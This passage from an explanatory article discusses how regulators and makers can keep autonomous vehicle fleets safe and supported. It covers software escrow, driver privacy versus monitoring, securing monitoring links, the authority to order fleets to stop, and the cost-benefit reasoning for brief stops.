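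Neither law can make a bankrupt company write software. When the American carmaker Fisker collapsed in 2024, a New York leasing company that was buying about 3,000 of its remaining cars learned that Fisker couldn't move the cars' data to another server.

Escrow could help. The maker would leave its source code, build tools and instructions with a neutral holder, who would release them if the maker went out of business or ended support early. The signing keys would be more dangerous to store, so the holder should split them among several custodians.

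Somebody would also have to pay the engineers. A small team might cost €600,000 a year, which is €60 per vehicle for a fleet of 10,000 but €15,000 for each of the supermarket's forty robots. A maker could cover this cost for popular models by paying into a bond at the time of sale, but setting a retirement date from the start makes more sense for a tiny fleet.

### Drivers' privacy and makers' secrets

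In-service monitoring works better with more data, but a car's data can show where its owner sleeps, worships and sees a doctor. In December 2024, *Der Spiegel* and the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, revealed that a Volkswagen subsidiary had left data from about 800,000 electric cars exposed online, including precise locations for about 460,000 of them.

Local processing avoids much of this risk. The car analyses its own network traffic and sends the maker only an alert, such as a count of rejected commands, without its position or route. It keeps the detailed record on board for perhaps 30 days, in case an investigator gets permission to read it. This protects drivers well, but makes it harder to detect an attack that looks suspicious only when data from a thousand cars is compared. An intruder who controls the car's computer could also suppress the alert, so the analysis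 should run on a separate chip.

Manufacturers have their own reason to withhold data, since competitors could learn a lot from incident reports. The International Transport Forum wants authorities to require reports of safety-relevant incidents, along with the distances driven and the conditions, and thinks near misses may be useful too. Authorities can address the concern about competitors by letting vetted inspectors see everything and publishing only totals. That concern is a much weaker reason to withhold data from the inspectors themselves.

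### Monitoring as a way in

The systems that monitor a fleet also attract attackers. In 2020, intruders hid malicious code in an update to SolarWinds' network monitoring software, and about 18,000 customers installed it. The Pentagon's continuous authorisation shows the status of all a system's security controls on one dashboard, which helps the official in charge but would also help a spy find the weakest system.

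A maker can limit the danger by making the monitoring link one-way, with hardware that lets reports out of the vehicle but no commands in. A one-way link can't carry an order to stop, so a fleet that needs remote stopping has to keep at least one route in. The maker should give that route separate keys and allow it to carry only a few simple commands. FedRAMP also tells providers not to weaken a system's security to make scanning easier, which rules out shortcuts such as a shared administrator password for the scanner.

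### Who can order a fleet to stop?

An aviation authority can ground every aircraft of one design within hours. Most road authorities have weaker or narrower powers. NHTSA can order a manufacturer to recall a defective model, but generally can't forbid owners to drive it in the meantime. An American state can suspend an operator's permit, as California did with Cruise, but only within its own borders. CISA can order federal civilian agencies to disconnect a product. In January 2024 it gave them 48 hours to disconnect Ivanti remote-access devices that attackers were exploiting, but the order didn't apply to private companies with the same devices.

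The maker or operator can usually stop a connected fleet fastest. An authority that wants a stop within ten minutes therefore has to reach someone on duty who can send the command. Ten providers did not respond to FedRAMP, which is a good reason to test in advance whether that person can be reached.

Stopping can also cause harm. When Waymo's taxis halted at dark traffic lights in San Francisco, they blocked other traffic, and delaying an ambulance could kill someone. Passengers also have to travel some other way. According to Waymo, its cars drove nearly 4 million miles a week in early 2026 and had about 0.7 injury crashes per million miles, compared with roughly 3.7 for human drivers. If people drove all those miles instead, stopping for a week would cause about twelve extra injury crashes. If a successful attack would cause a hundred, stopping for a week would make sense only if the chance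 of a successful attack that week was above 12%.

By the same calculation, stopping for an hour would cause less than a tenth of a crash on average. An authority can therefore justify a brief stop on weak evidence, as long as extending the stop requires better evidence. An order that expires after a few hours unless someone renews it would do this. The vehicles should normally finish their trips or park somewhere safe rather than stop where they are.

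An attacker who gained access to the fleet-wide stop command could bring a city's traffic to a standstill without breaking into any of the cars. Requiring two people in different organisations to approve the command would make this much harder, but would delay a stop by a few minutes. That delay is acceptable when the evidence of an attack is a stolen password, but not when cars are already crashing, so each vehicle also needs a simple backup controller that can stop it without waiting for an order.
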